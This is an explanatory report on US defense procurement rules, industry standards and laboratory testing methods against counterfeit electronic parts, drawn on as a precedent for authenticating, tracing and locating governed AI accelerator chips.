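# Defense rules against counterfeit chips as a precedent for authenticating and tracing AI accelerators

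## What counterfeit chips are and how they reach buyers

A counterfeit chip is an integrated circuit that a seller knowingly misrepresents as an authentic, unmodified product of the company whose name it carries. Most reported counterfeits are old chips that someone has removed from scrapped circuit boards, cleaned, relabeled and sold as new, rather than copies. Such chips have turned up in cars and medical devices, but the US military has had particular trouble with them because it keeps equipment running for decades after manufacturers have stopped making the parts inside. Since about 2009, the US defense and aerospace sectors have responded with purchasing rules, inspection standards, markings, embedded identity chips and certified factories. These tools may also be relevant to the chips that train and run AI models. A law or an international agreement could require owners to register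 those chips, and a regulator would then have to track each one from the factory to the data center.

### From wafer to circuit board

A chip's original manufacturer is the company that designs it or makes it under its own name. Many send their designs to a foundry, a contract factory that prints many copies of the circuit on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. An assembly house cuts the wafer into dies, each carrying one chip's circuits. It then seals each die in a package with metal leads and tests the finished chip. The marking on top of the package gives the maker, part number, grade and production lot.

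*Anti-Counterfeit Techniques* (Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor, 2013) examines what a dishonest participant could do at each stage of this sequence. A thief at the design stage can steal the circuit files or tamper with them. A foundry can understate its yield, the share of good dies on a wafer, and secretly sell the surplus. The assembly house can do the same and can also print a false label.

The finished chip then reaches buyers directly from the original manufacturer, through an authorized supplier, or through an independent distributor. An authorized supplier has the manufacturer's written permission to sell or make the part. An independent distributor, also called a broker, has no such permission and buys and resells on the open market. Every kind of counterfeit can enter through a broker. A board assembler or equipment maker solders the chip into place, a defense contractor delivers the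 equipment, and years later someone scraps it. Many counterfeits enter the supply chain at this last stage, as chips reclaimed from scrapped equipment. Guin and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States properly recycled only a quarter of its electronic waste in 2009; much of the rest fed a trade in reclaimed chips.

Counterfeits reach buyers through authorized sellers as well as unauthorized ones. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2010), surveyed 387 companies and organizations about the years 2005 to 2008. Of the manufacturers that had come across counterfeits of their own products, half knew of sales by brokers, and 21 percent knew of sales by authorized distributors. Returned goods are one likely reason. Some 61 percent of manufacturers resold returns and bought-back stock, and 17 percent had received counterfeits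 from individual customers. A counterfeit can therefore pass through the original manufacturer's warehouse and be resold with records that trace it to that manufacturer.

Suspect parts can reach a buyer by a tangled route. *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2012) includes a case that the Senate Armed Services Committee traced for a hearing in November 2011, involving transistors in the night-vision and targeting system of a Navy helicopter, the SH-60B. A company in Shenzhen, China, sold the transistors to a British distributor, which sold them to a Californian distributor, which sold them to a broadcasting-equipment firm in Massachusetts. That firm discarded them in a 72-pound mixed lot of electronic scrap, which went to a recycler that also distributed parts. Because the transistors were in what looked like their original packaging,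 the recycler sold them as new to a Texas subcontractor, which supplied the defense company Raytheon. The recycler later offered other parts from the same lot to two more customers, and both refused them. A laboratory working for one of those customers classed the parts as suspect counterfeit, meaning that credible evidence, though not proof, gave reason to doubt they were genuine. The recycler did not tell the Texas firm about this finding. Raytheon, six transfers away from Shenzhen, learned of the problem from the Senate's investigation.

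### The seven types

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes AS6171, a standard for laboratories that test parts for counterfeiting. *SAE AS6171* (Azarian, 2022), an overview by the chair of the committee responsible for the standard, lists seven types of counterfeit, the same seven that Guin and colleagues use.

- Recycled parts are used parts from scrapped equipment that a seller offers as new. In December 2009 a chip fell out of its socket in the ice detector of a P-8A, a Navy patrol aircraft that Boeing was testing. BAE Systems, which made the detector, found that this chip and dozens from the same lot were used. The seller had reputedly offered them as an equipment maker's excess stock, according to New Electronics' *US Senate committee finds anti counterfeiting programmes 'woefully lacking'*.
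- Remarked parts carry a false label that gives another grade, date or maker. Toohey (2011), in *Counterfeit Semiconductors*, testimony for the US chip industry's trade association, relays a reporter's visit to a dealer in the Chinese town of Guiyu. The dealer's staff sanded the markings off used commercial chips and relabeled them as military ones, which are supposed to survive extreme temperatures. The date codes were invented too, since the chips came from the 1980s and 1990s and customers wanted something newer than 2000.
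- Overproduced parts are those that a contracted factory makes beyond the number ordered and sells without permission. A foundry that gets 900 good dies from a batch and reports 800 has 100 to sell.
- Out-of-specification parts have failed the manufacturer's tests and reach the market anyway. Several manufacturers told the Bureau of Industry and Security that testing facilities had not properly disposed of parts meant for scrap.
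- Cloned parts are copies of a design by someone with no right to it, who has either taken a genuine chip apart to learn its layout or stolen the design files. The helicopter transistors may belong here. Fairchild Semiconductor, whose name they bore, told the Senate committee that it believed they were not its devices, though another maker's transistors under a false label would fit that answer equally well.
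- Tampered parts contain a deliberate, hidden change. An example would be a radar chip that behaves normally until it receives a certain signal and then shuts down. The release of AS6171 current in 2022 did not yet cover this type.
- Forged documents make a part look like something it is not. A seller can copy a genuine certificate of conformance, which states that a particular lot meets its specification, and attach it to a different lot. For old parts the manufacturer may no longer have the records to expose the trick.

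The categories overlap. The P-8A chip, for example, was both recycled and remarked. Those two types made up more than 80 percent of reported counterfeits, according to Guin and colleagues, but the figure dates from 2013 and covers only the counterfeits people caught. Recycled and remarked chips can have visible flaws, such as sanding marks and bent leads. An overproduced chip comes off the same production line as the legal ones, with the same circuits and very likely the same label, so the small number reported is weak evidence of how many exist.

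A recycled chip also tends to work, at least at first, so an equipment maker's ordinary tests can miss it. The chipmaker Xilinx, whose name was on the P-8A parts, told the Senate committee that nobody could readily predict how much life such devices had left. In 2010, L-3 Display Systems, which makes cockpit displays, saw the failure rate of one of its memory chips rise from 8.5 to 27 percent, and tests then showed that the chip's surface had been recoated. By then the company had installed chips from the suspect lot in more than 500 display units. The C-130J transport aircraft uses similar displays. *Combating Counterfeit Components in the DoD Supply Chain*, from the Defense Department information center DSIAC, records that the counterfeit chips in that aircraft were secondhand Samsung devices from the 1990s.

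### Why the military ends up on the open market

Military equipment can stay in service for decades after its chips go out of production, which explains most of the military's exposure to counterfeits. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of the F-15 fighter, which entered service in 1975 and was due to fly well past 2010, while a commercial chip may stay in production for as little as two years. Once the original manufacturer and its authorized suppliers run out, a purchasing officer can have the circuit redesigned, which is slow and expensive, find a substitute or an aftermarket maker, or look for old stock among brokers. Heavy use of equipment in Iraq and Afghanistan had also reduced the stockpiles that the services had bought in advance.

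The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, set up a fictitious company to buy parts on internet trading platforms. GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) reports that none of the 16 parts it received was legitimate. Seven had real part numbers for out-of-production components of important weapons, and all seven failed inspection. Some sellers delivered parts under numbers that Senate staff had made up. Sixteen purchases are too few to estimate how common counterfeits are, but they show that some sellers would label a chip with whatever part number a customer asked for.

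Counterfeiters also target parts that are still in production. Such parts accounted for 68 percent of the counterfeit incidents that microcircuit manufacturers reported for 2008 in the Commerce survey, down from 93 percent in 2005. Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report*, a review of suspect parts reported to the industry database ERAI, finds that counterfeiters still target parts that authorized distributors have readily available. This is partly because manufacturers' reports cover the whole market, and the military is a small part of it. For 2008 they reported 2,284 incidents in industrial and commercial products and 138 in products from the military's list of qualified manufacturers. Price is the other reason. Toohey blamed government buyers for choosing the cheapest offer even when an authorized source existed. His association's members stood to gain from a rule against brokers, but the production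 figures support his claim, because buyers of current parts, unlike some buyers of 30-year-old ones, usually have an alternative to a broker.

### The Senate inquiry

In March 2011 the Senate Armed Services Committee announced an investigation of counterfeit parts. Its staff asked large defense contractors and some of their testing companies for every suspected case from 2009 and 2010, and received about 1,800, covering roughly a million individual parts. They then traced about 100 of the cases back from buyer to seller. More than 70 percent led to China, and most of the rest led to known resale points for Chinese parts in Canada and Britain.

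The committee published its findings in May 2012 as the *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain* (2012). The vast majority of the 1,800 cases appeared never to have been reported to the Defense Department or criminal authorities, according to GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016). The department did not yet require such reports. L-3's display division knew about its memory chips in November 2010, but the Air Force did not hear until September 2011, one day before Senate staff were due to discuss the matter with the aircraft's program office. Boeing took more than a year and a half to tell the Navy about the P-8A. In December 2011, before the final report came out, Congress passed a law that led to the reporting duties and purchasing rules now in force.

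The 1,800 figure does not measure how many counterfeits the military had. The committee's chairman, Carl Levin, called the companies it had asked "just a slice" of defense contracting, and there was no count of all the parts those companies had bought. Other commonly cited figures are no more reliable. Toohey told the committee that the military and its suppliers had discovered more than 9,356 incidents in 2008, up from 3,868 in 2005. But in the underlying Commerce survey, original manufacturers reported 8,644 of the 2008 incidents, across all their markets, and a single incident could involve one part or a thousand. Toohey's testimony attributed the often-repeated estimate that 15 percent of the Pentagon's spare chips were counterfeit to unnamed experts in a 2008 magazine article. The committee concluded that the Defense Department did not know the extent of the problem, according to IndustryWeek's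 *Senate Report Reveals Extent of Chinese Counterfeit Parts in Defense Industry* (2012).

### Genuine, traceable, located

These cases raise three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the part is genuine, where it has been, and who holds it now.

Authentication means checking whether a part is what the seller says it is. Often only the original manufacturer can do this quickly. Until 2008, US customs officers who suspected a shipment photographed the markings on a chip and sent the picture to the company named on it, which looked up the codes in its confidential records. Toohey says this settled almost 85 percent of requests very quickly. The method can miss a counterfeit marked with a code copied from a real chip, because that code is also in the records.

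Traceability is a record of everyone who has held a part, from the original manufacturer to the present owner. Toohey pointed out that even an authentic chip can be bad if somebody has stored it improperly or exposed it to static electricity, and that many brokers could not show where their stock had been. The Samsung chips were also authentic, and a test of the die alone would have shown that, but the seller had hidden their earlier use in other equipment.

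The defense literature pays less attention to who currently holds a part, because the buyer normally has it, but the question becomes urgent once a suspect part is discovered. By late 2011 the committee had found that one Shenzhen company, Hong Dark, had supplied more than 28,000 parts to L-3 through a Californian distributor, and that at least 14,000 of them were suspect. Neither L-3 nor the committee knew whether the rest were authentic, and L-3 had not yet worked out which military systems they might be in.

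An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the calculations used in training and running AI models, and a governed accelerator is one that a law or agreement requires to be registered, located or limited in use. Its regulator would keep a registry of every such chip made, listing its identity, holder and location. Above all, the regulator must be able to establish who holds each chip now, and again next month. It needs a chip's history mainly when the chip goes missing or turns up in the wrong place, to find the last holder who can account for it. It needs authentication only to confirm that the chip in the rack is the one in the registry, and not a broken or cheaper chip under a copied serial number. The regulator's main worry is diversion, which means moving a genuine chip to a user or place that the law or the seller's terms forbid. None of the seven counterfeit types covers this. A smuggled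 accelerator can pass every test for counterfeiting, and its holder, unlike a defense buyer, has good reason to avoid having it tested.

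## Choosing whom to buy from

The simplest defense against counterfeit chips is to buy from sellers who are unlikely to have any. The Defense Department tells its contractors how to do this in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which adds department-specific rules to the purchasing rules for all federal agencies. Two standard contract clauses matter most. Clause 252.246-7008 (the "sources clause") ranks suppliers and specifies what a contractor must do when it buys from a less trustworthy one. Clause 252.246-7007 (the "system clause") requires larger contractors to run a permanent system for keeping counterfeits out.

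### The order of sources

Under DFARS's *Sources of Electronic Parts* (2023), a contractor must try suppliers in this order:

1. The original manufacturer, its authorized suppliers, and sellers who get the parts exclusively from these. The contractor must buy here if the part is still in production or if any of these sellers has it in stock. Production includes the work of an authorized aftermarket manufacturer, a company that makes the part from the original designs with the original company's permission.
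2. Contractor-approved suppliers, meaning sellers who have no agreement with the original manufacturer but whom the contractor has judged trustworthy. The contractor may turn to them only for parts that are out of production and that nobody in the first group has in stock.
3. Anyone else, if neither of these groups can supply the part. The contractor must then promptly notify the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the government. It must also take responsibility for inspecting, testing and authenticating the parts, and show the government the results on request.

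In its final rule, the Department of Defense (2016) considerably limited the use of approved suppliers by changing "or" to "and", so that a part qualifies only if it is both out of production and out of stock. A chip that the manufacturer still makes but has sold out of for a year does not qualify. A contractor that cannot wait must follow the rules for unapproved sellers, which require notice and testing, even if it buys from a broker it knows well. This strictness is sensible because counterfeiters also copy the labels of parts in current production.

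Contractors choose their own suppliers using recognized industry standards, not a government list, and are responsible for the authenticity of the parts those suppliers deliver. The government can audit and reject a contractor's choice, but the contractor may keep buying from the supplier until the government notifies it otherwise. In a 2018 rule, the Department of Defense said it would generally check these choices when it reviews a contractor's whole purchasing system. A broker may therefore have supplied parts for some time before a government auditor examines why the contractor trusted it.

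The duties to notify and test also apply when a subcontractor refuses to accept the clause, or when the contractor cannot confirm that a part is unused and that the seller has kept it apart from used, refurbished, reclaimed or returned parts. The second condition covers authorized suppliers too. The Commerce Department's survey found that many manufacturers resell returned stock, so a contractor cannot assume that an authorized source stocks only new parts.

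Under a separate traceability duty, a contractor that is neither the manufacturer nor an authorized supplier must have a way to track parts from the original manufacturer to the government's acceptance of the finished product. The effort can vary with the harm a failed part would do. If the contractor cannot trace a particular part this way, it must have that part inspected, tested and authenticated, whoever sold it.

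When contractors take parts from government stock, the same rules apply, but the government is responsible for the parts' authenticity, and the contractor can charge the cost of testing to the contract. If a part turns out to be counterfeit, the government replaces it for free and considers giving the contractor more time. A contractor must still follow the order of sources when buying from a supplier approved by DMEA, the department's accreditor of trusted chip suppliers.

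### Two hundred memory chips

Suppose a contractor repairs radar displays and needs 200 pieces of a memory chip that went out of production in 2008. It first asks the original manufacturer and the authorized distributors, who have 40 left between them. It also looks for an authorized aftermarket manufacturer. If one still makes the chip, the contractor cannot turn to a broker, even if the manufacturer charges several times as much, because the sources clause has no exception for cost.

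Nobody makes the chip. The contractor buys the 40 chips and asks the government for more, without success. An independent distributor on the contractor's approved list then offers the other 160. The distributor has an invoice from an equipment maker that sold off surplus stock, but nothing to show where the equipment maker got the chips.

The contractor may buy the chips, since the part is out of production and the authorized sellers have run out. But the record stops one step short of the original manufacturer, so the contractor has to have the chips tested. It must also notify the contracting officer if it cannot confirm that they are unused, just as it would after buying from an unapproved supplier. An invoice for surplus stock is poor evidence that chips are unused, given where the P-8A's used chips supposedly came from. For chips this old, using an approved supplier may save the contractor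 very little work, and the main benefit is a better chance of getting real chips.

If the laboratory finds signs of sanding under the labels, the contractor must quarantine the lot and report it to the contracting officer and to the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), the shared database of suspect parts. The contractor may not return the chips to the seller unless someone later shows that they are authentic. This rule can make it harder for the contractor to recover its money, but it keeps the seller from offering the same lot to another customer, as the recycler in the Navy helicopter case did.

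The contractor still needs 160 chips. It can look for another lot or pay for a redesign that uses a chip still in production. It would have avoided the problem if it had bought a few hundred spares in 2008.

### What a contractor's system must contain

The second clause, DFARS's *Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023), has twelve criteria for the contractor's system, several of which concern buying. The contractor must use suppliers in the order above, track parts back to the original manufacturer, and manage obsolete parts so that authentic ones remain available for as long as the equipment is in use.

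The contractor must also train its staff, inspect and test parts against set criteria for accepting or rejecting them, and have a way to quickly determine whether a suspect part is counterfeit. It chooses tests based on how likely a counterfeit is, how likely the test is to catch it, and how much harm an undetected one could do. A visual check might be enough for a cheap part from an authorized distributor, while a broker's lot for a flight computer would need much more testing. However, the contractor has to consider the possible harm only if someone has told it what that harm is, and a subcontractor several steps removed from the aircraft may know only the part number.

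The contractor must quarantine and report any suspect part it finds, and it needs procedures to stop counterfeits from spreading. The remaining criteria require it to keep up with counterfeiters' methods, screen GIDEP reports before buying or using parts, maintain the system, and pass the requirements on to its subcontractors.

The system clause binds only contractors subject to the Cost Accounting Standards, which are federal bookkeeping rules for larger contracts. Small businesses are exempt from those standards, and the department also leaves the clause out of contracts it reserves for them. But a contractor that is bound must put the requirements into its subcontracts for electronic parts, and the subcontract version omits the sentence that limits the clause to large firms. A ten-person broker may therefore have to comply with the system clause when it sells a chip to Raytheon, but not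 when it sells the same chip directly to the military. The sources clause has no such exemption, and it passes down from one subcontractor to the next, stopping only at the original manufacturer.

A chain of contracts covers only the companies that take part in a particular defense order. In the helicopter case, it would have run from Raytheon to the Texas subcontractor and perhaps to the recycler. The companies that handled the transistors before the recycler had no contract connected with the Navy. This is a serious limitation for AI accelerators, because a chip traded on the open market soon passes to people who have no contract with the manufacturer or the government. To follow the chip further, a regulator would need a law that places a duty on every holder.

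### Three standards for three kinds of company

The DFARS clauses contain little practical detail, but contractors can rely on industry standards for it. SAE International publishes the AS6171 testing standard and separate standards for equipment makers, independent distributors and authorized distributors.

AS5553 is for companies that buy chips to put into equipment. A company that adopts it writes a plan for controlling counterfeits, which covers how it will keep parts available, assess suppliers, word purchase orders, verify what arrives, and isolate and report anything suspect. SAE first issued the standard in 2009, and it had reached revision D by 2022.

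AS6081 is for independent distributors. Because they buy on the open market, the standard requires stricter checks. Distributors must vet their sources, tell customers when they cannot trace a part to the manufacturer, inspect and test incoming lots, and keep suspect parts out of circulation. The first edition dates from 2012 and revision A from 2023.

AS6496, which SAE published in 2014, is for authorized distributors. Their stock comes from the manufacturer, so they do not normally need to test it for authenticity. They do have to keep counterfeits out of it by preserving the records that link parts to the manufacturer and checking returned goods before restocking them.

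A contractor can use AS6081 certification as a reason to approve a broker. But the certificate covers the broker's procedures, and the contractor remains responsible for the chips.

### Who pays for a counterfeit

Under many defense contracts, the government reimburses the contractor's "allowable" costs. A separate DFARS rule, 231.205-71, makes the cost of counterfeit parts unallowable, along with the cost of the rework to remove them. Rework can cost far more than the parts. Replacing one of L-3's suspect memory chips, for example, means taking a cockpit display out of service, opening it and testing it again.

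A contractor can still recover these costs if it meets three conditions. The department must have reviewed and approved the contractor's system for avoiding counterfeits. The contractor must have bought the parts as the sources clause requires, or received them from the government. It must also give written notice within 60 days of learning about the problem. This last condition gives contractors a financial reason to report quickly, which did not exist during Boeing's long delay over the P-8A.

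The department can also act before anyone finds a counterfeit. If a contractor fails to maintain an acceptable anti-counterfeiting system, the contracting officer can disapprove its purchasing system, withhold payments, or both. This gives contractors a reason to maintain their anti-counterfeiting systems even if they have never found a counterfeit.

With this much money at stake, companies cared how the rule defined "counterfeit." The 2013 proposed rule defined the term broadly enough to cover some genuine parts that did not perform as required. According to the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2014), the notice that accompanied the final rule, 23 respondents commented on the definitions. Several objected that a manufacturer's honest mistake could make a new part "counterfeit" and leave the contractor to pay for it. The department agreed to limit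 the term to parts that somebody had misrepresented. One respondent wanted to include reckless and negligent misrepresentation, so that sellers could not avoid responsibility by ignoring problems. The department refused because, it said, a supplier's carelessness does not affect whether a part is counterfeit.

Under the current definition, a part is counterfeit only if someone "knowingly" misrepresented it, but that person need not be the contractor. A contractor that was deceived may still have to pay to replace the parts. Contractors must also quarantine and report a part once there is reasonable doubt about its authenticity, even without proof of fraud.

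These penalties work because the government is the customer and can refuse to pay. A regulator of AI accelerators would usually have no payment to withhold from the data center that owns the chips. It would need other leverage, such as fines or the power to block further sales.

### From the 2011 law to the 2026 overhaul

The clauses come from section 818 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2012, which became law on December 31, 2011, during the Senate's investigation. Congress told the department to define counterfeit parts, make contractors responsible for detecting them, require reports, and write rules on the use of "trusted suppliers". The department published its proposal in May 2013. Some of the 50 respondents wanted more time, and one wanted another 12 months. The department replied that it could not wait, and issued the final rule in May 2014.

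That rule created the system clause. The law had listed nine criteria for a contractor's system, and the department added three: keeping up with trends in counterfeiting, screening GIDEP reports, and controlling obsolete parts. The last most directly addresses why the military ends up buying from brokers.

The 2014 rule left unclear how far back a contractor had to trace its parts and how it should judge risk. The Department of Defense held a public meeting on these questions in June 2014, with 79 registered attendees, and proposed a clause on sources the following year. The final version, issued in August 2016, replaced the term "trusted supplier" with "contractor-approved supplier", which is more accurate since the contractor decides which suppliers to trust. Congress amended section 818 twice during this process, and the sources clause reflects both amendments.

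The rules then survived a large deregulation effort. In 2025 President Trump ordered that the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the purchasing rules for all federal agencies, contain only what is required by law or needed for sound purchasing. The Defense Department, which now also uses the name Department of War, cut back its own supplement too. Its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* directed contracting officers to use a new text on quality assurance from February 1, 2026, before any formal amendment. The new text keeps the order of sources, all twelve criteria and both clauses. Section 818 probably protected these provisions, since the department cannot use a memorandum to drop what Congress has required by law.

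### Barring chips by maker

A newer law, section 5949 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023, bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese companies: the foundry SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The ban takes effect on December 23, 2027, and the government can add other companies with ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It covers even authentic chips, because Congress worries that someone could have put a hidden function into them during production. For critical systems, such as weapons and intelligence networks, the ban also covers products that contain none of these chips but use other products that do. For example, an agency could not buy a ground station that controls a drone containing one of the chips.

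In February 2026 the FAR Council (2026), which writes the FAR, proposed how to carry this out. Before making an offer, a seller would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether its products contain the banned chips. It would start with information it has or can find, such as on manufacturers' websites. If that information did not answer the question, the seller would have to require its suppliers to make the same inquiry and certify the result, and they might have to ask their own suppliers. By submitting the offer, the seller would certify that it had made the inquiry and would supply no banned chips except those it disclosed.

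A seller that discovers a banned chip after winning the contract would have 72 hours to report it, although the law would have allowed up to 60 days. A company that reports on time would be safe from civil liability if another company made the product. If it made the product itself, it would also have to show a thorough, documented effort to find and remove the chips. The rule would apply to even the smallest purchases, but agencies could keep equipment they already own and continue buying spare parts for it. The contractor with the radar displays could probably use a CXMT memory chip in an old unit, but would still have to disclose the chip.

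The inquiry would be fairly shallow. The council expects it to take an average of about 12 hours a year for each of 45,900 companies that sell directly to the government, and about 4 hours for each of 229,500 suppliers. Companies would not need an outside audit, and they could rely on a supplier's certificate unless they had reason to doubt it. The council considered requiring evidence such as a hardware bill of materials, a list of every component in a product, but decided against it for now because of the likely cost and the industry's limited use of such lists. Even without this requirement, it estimates that the rule would cost about $1.9 billion over ten years, including $530 million in the first year.

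Section 5949 is in one respect a closer precedent for AI accelerators than the counterfeit clauses, because it deals with genuine chips that the law keeps out of certain places. But the proposed method depends on honest paperwork. It should catch a company that has never asked where its memory chips come from, though it would be much less effective against a supplier who puts another maker's name on an SMIC chip, since every later buyer could pass on the false certificate in good faith.

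The rule is also late. *Don't Let the Chips Fall Where They May*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives December 23, 2025 as the statutory deadline for the final version, but the council published its proposal almost two months after that date. Public comments closed on April 20, 2026, and the council appears not to have issued a final rule by early December. Companies therefore have about a year to prepare for a ban whose exact terms are still undecided.

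## Inspecting parts whose history is unknown

A contractor that cannot trace a chip to its manufacturer has to have it tested, and the main standard for this work is AS6171. SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016) treats testing as a fallback for when other measures, such as buying from an authorized source or redesigning the equipment, are unavailable or inadequate. It also warns that "no amount of testing can confirm an item as authentic." A laboratory can find signs that a chip is counterfeit, but only an unbroken chain of custody from the manufacturer can confirm that it is authentic.

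### Scoring the risk

Running every known test on every lot would be too expensive, so the standard ties the amount of testing to the risk. CALCE's *Counterfeit Mitigation* (2017), a briefing from the University of Maryland research center where Azarian works, explains the scoring. The buyer's engineer starts with three scores:

- Product risk is the harm that could follow if the equipment failed. It is 70 points if people could die or the military could lose an aircraft, 50 for severe injury or major damage, 30 for minor injury or a delay, and 10 if the only result would be an unplanned repair.
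- Component risk is the effect on the equipment if this particular chip stopped working completely.
- Supplier risk reflects the chance that the seller will deliver a counterfeit. A good record lowers this score, but never to zero for an unauthorized seller.

The engineer then adjusts the total for factors such as backup components, the chip's complexity and scarcity, and earlier reports of counterfeits. The adjusted total puts the chip in one of five tiers, each with a target for how well the tests should detect each known defect.

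| Risk tier | Score | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0–70 | 35% |
| Low | 71–110 | 50% |
| Moderate | 111–150 | 65% |
| High | 151–170 | 80% |
| Critical | Above 170 | 90% |

If the buyer does not specify a tier, the laboratory must run at least the moderate sequence, according to PJLabs' *AS6171 Working Document* (2023), a checklist for assessors who accredit laboratories.

*A Semi-Quantitative Risk Assessment Standard for Counterfeit Electronics Detection* (2014) describes the method as it stood while the standard was still in development. The term "semi-quantitative" fits because the scores are judgments expressed as numbers. Because the engineer adds the scores instead of multiplying them, a chip from a dubious broker for a harmless product can get the same testing as a chip from a reputable broker for a missile, even though the first is much more likely to be counterfeit. A single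 point can also matter a great deal, since a score of 151 instead of 150 raises the target from 65 to 80 percent. In 2022 Azarian listed better ways of quantifying risk among the field's needs.

### What each test can reveal

The laboratory then chooses its tests. The standard includes model test sequences for each tier, starting with the cheapest and easiest of the effective tests. The default moderate sequence for complex chips has ten steps: four kinds of visual and solvent inspection, a check of the dimensions, two kinds of X-ray fluorescence, an X-ray image, an internal inspection and a basic electrical test.

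Visual inspection comes first. An inspector looks over the whole lot, then examines a sample under magnification. Scratches, sanding marks, reworked pins and labels that differ from chip to chip suggest that someone has reused or relabeled the parts.

Solvents can expose a false surface. A counterfeiter who has sanded off a label may hide the damage under a thin coating and print a new label on top. The laboratory that worked for GAO used mineral spirits and alcohol to check whether the print would come off, and acetone to remove the coating. It also had Dynasolve, which breaks down epoxy, for coatings that withstand acetone. These tests do not suit every part, because some solvents also remove genuine labels.

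X-ray fluorescence identifies the metals in a chip's pins. The instrument directs X-rays at a pin, and each element in the pin gives off X-rays at characteristic energies. The military specification for the parts that GAO bought required the pins' metal to contain at least 3 percent lead, so a part with a pin that contains no lead fails the specification.

An inspector can use an ordinary X-ray to see inside the package without opening it. The inspector compares the size and shape of the die, and the layout of the fine wires that connect it to the pins, across parts in the same lot. Differences are suspicious, but an X-ray does not show the tiny markings on the die.

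Scanning electron microscopy shows the outside of a chip in much more detail and can reveal grinding or sandblasting on surfaces that look smooth under an ordinary microscope. The default moderate sequence does not include it.

Opening the package gives the most direct evidence, but it destroys the chip. The technician removes the lid or dissolves the plastic, then reads the markings on the die, which may include the maker, a part number, a revision and a copyright year. A die from a company other than the one marked on the package is usually enough to identify a counterfeit.

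Electrical tests check whether a chip meets the specifications in its data sheet. The basic version measures steady voltages and currents at room temperature. More demanding versions measure speed and function from the lowest to the highest rated temperature, run the chip under stress for a long period (burn-in), or repeatedly heat and cool it. These more demanding tests help catch commercial chips with military labels, which may work well on a laboratory bench. Skipping them can let a bad chip reach an assembled circuit board. Goetz and Varma's *Counterfeit Electronic Components Identification* describes a case at a major defense contractor in which the problem was discovered when two assembled boards failed a test.

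For higher tiers, laboratories can add acoustic microscopy, which uses ultrasound to find gaps between layers, and Raman and infrared spectroscopy, which identify the materials in the package. They can also reconstruct a chip's layout and compare it with that of a genuine chip.

### Computing the coverage

The standard rates a test plan by its counterfeit defect coverage. The calculation begins with a list of 69 defects, such as traces of an earlier label, a broken internal wire or an electrical value outside the specification. A table gives the confidence that each test will find each defect. These figures come from what CALCE calls "consensus data" gathered by the standard's committee.

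The laboratory combines the figures for all its tests to get one value per defect. If one test has a 40 percent chance of finding a defect and another has a 50 percent chance, for example, and their misses are independent, the two together have a 70 percent chance. Coverage is the average of these values over all the defects relevant to the type of part:

coverage = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ) / m

Here c₁ is the combined confidence for the first defect and m is the number of defects. If a defect's value is zero, the laboratory must report it as "not covered". If the value is above zero but below the tier's target, the defect is "under-covered".

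CALCE works through a low-risk example for complex chips, where the target is 50 percent. Coverage rises as the laboratory adds each test:

| Test added | Coverage so far |
|---|---|
| General visual inspection of the whole lot | 17.6% |
| Detailed visual inspection of a sample | 41.3% |
| Check for remarking | 42.0% |
| Check for resurfacing | 42.5% |
| X-ray fluorescence of the pins' finish | 44.1% |
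| X-ray image | 54.3% |

Azarian presented the underlying risk method to failure analysts in *An Overview of Risk-Based EEE Counterfeit Part Detection Based on SAE AS6171* (2018).

The example plan passes with average coverage of 54 percent, but it does not cover 14 defects at all. Eight of these concern the chip's electrical behavior or programming, and the plan has no electrical test. Another 16 defects are under-covered, including "wrong die", at 37.5 percent, and improper markings on the die, at 2.5 percent. A laboratory can therefore meet the low-risk target with a plan that would probably miss another company's die in a well-made package. The moderate sequence adds four tests to the plan's six, and two of them, opening the package and measuring voltages and currents, address these gaps.

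The average also weights rare and common defects equally. When CALCE analyzed 671 suspect or nonconforming parts reported to ERAI, flaws on the surface of the package were the most common. This supports doing visual inspection first, but the count is biased because laboratories examine the surface of every chip and the inside of very few.

SAE International's *AS6171/1 Suspect/Counterfeit Test Evaluation Method* (2016) also describes a procedure for finding the test sequence with the highest coverage for a given cost and time. Laboratories may use it for every risk tier except critical. The procedure can save money, but it selects the tests that raise average coverage most cheaply, so a buyer should read the list of uncovered defects before looking at the score.

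### What the laboratory reports

Before testing, the laboratory must check GIDEP, ERAI or similar databases for earlier problems with the same type of part. Its report must give the test plan's coverage and list the defects that the plan covered inadequately or not at all. The report must also state whether the laboratory compared the parts with an authentic sample, the data sheet limits, or only the other parts in the lot.

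One conclusive finding, such as a package with no die in it, can be enough, but several weaker ones may not be, because a scratched chip may only have been handled carelessly. When a laboratory finds a suspect part, it must stop testing the lot and notify the customer, who can reject the lot or pay for more tests. If it finds none, it certifies that the parts passed the required tests and that these produced no evidence of counterfeiting, but not that the parts are authentic.

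### GAO's test purchases

GAO's undercover purchases in 2011 and 2012 are a rare public record of how a set of tests performed on the same parts. GAO's fictitious company applied to three internet trading platforms. Two accepted it, and neither contacted its references. The company asked for new parts in their original packaging and received responses from 396 sellers, 334 of them in China. For each part, GAO chose the first of the cheapest sellers to supply enough information to complete the purchase.

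Of the 16 purchases, seven were for real part numbers that were obsolete or rare, five were for real part numbers with dates later than the last production run, and four were for part numbers that had never existed. GAO sent the 12 purchases with real part numbers to SMT Corp., a testing laboratory, which classed them all as suspect counterfeit. GAO did not have the other four tested because there were no genuine parts to compare them with.

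This is how many purchases failed each test. Where a test did not suit every part, the table shows how many the laboratory tested.

| Test | Seven obsolete or rare parts | Five parts with impossible dates |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | 7 | 5 |
| Opening the package and examining the die | 6 | 3 |
| Scanning electron microscopy | 5 | 5 |
| X-ray fluorescence | 4 | 2 |
| X-ray image | 2 | 1 |
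| Dynasolve | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Ordinary solvents | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Package dimensions | 1 | 0 |
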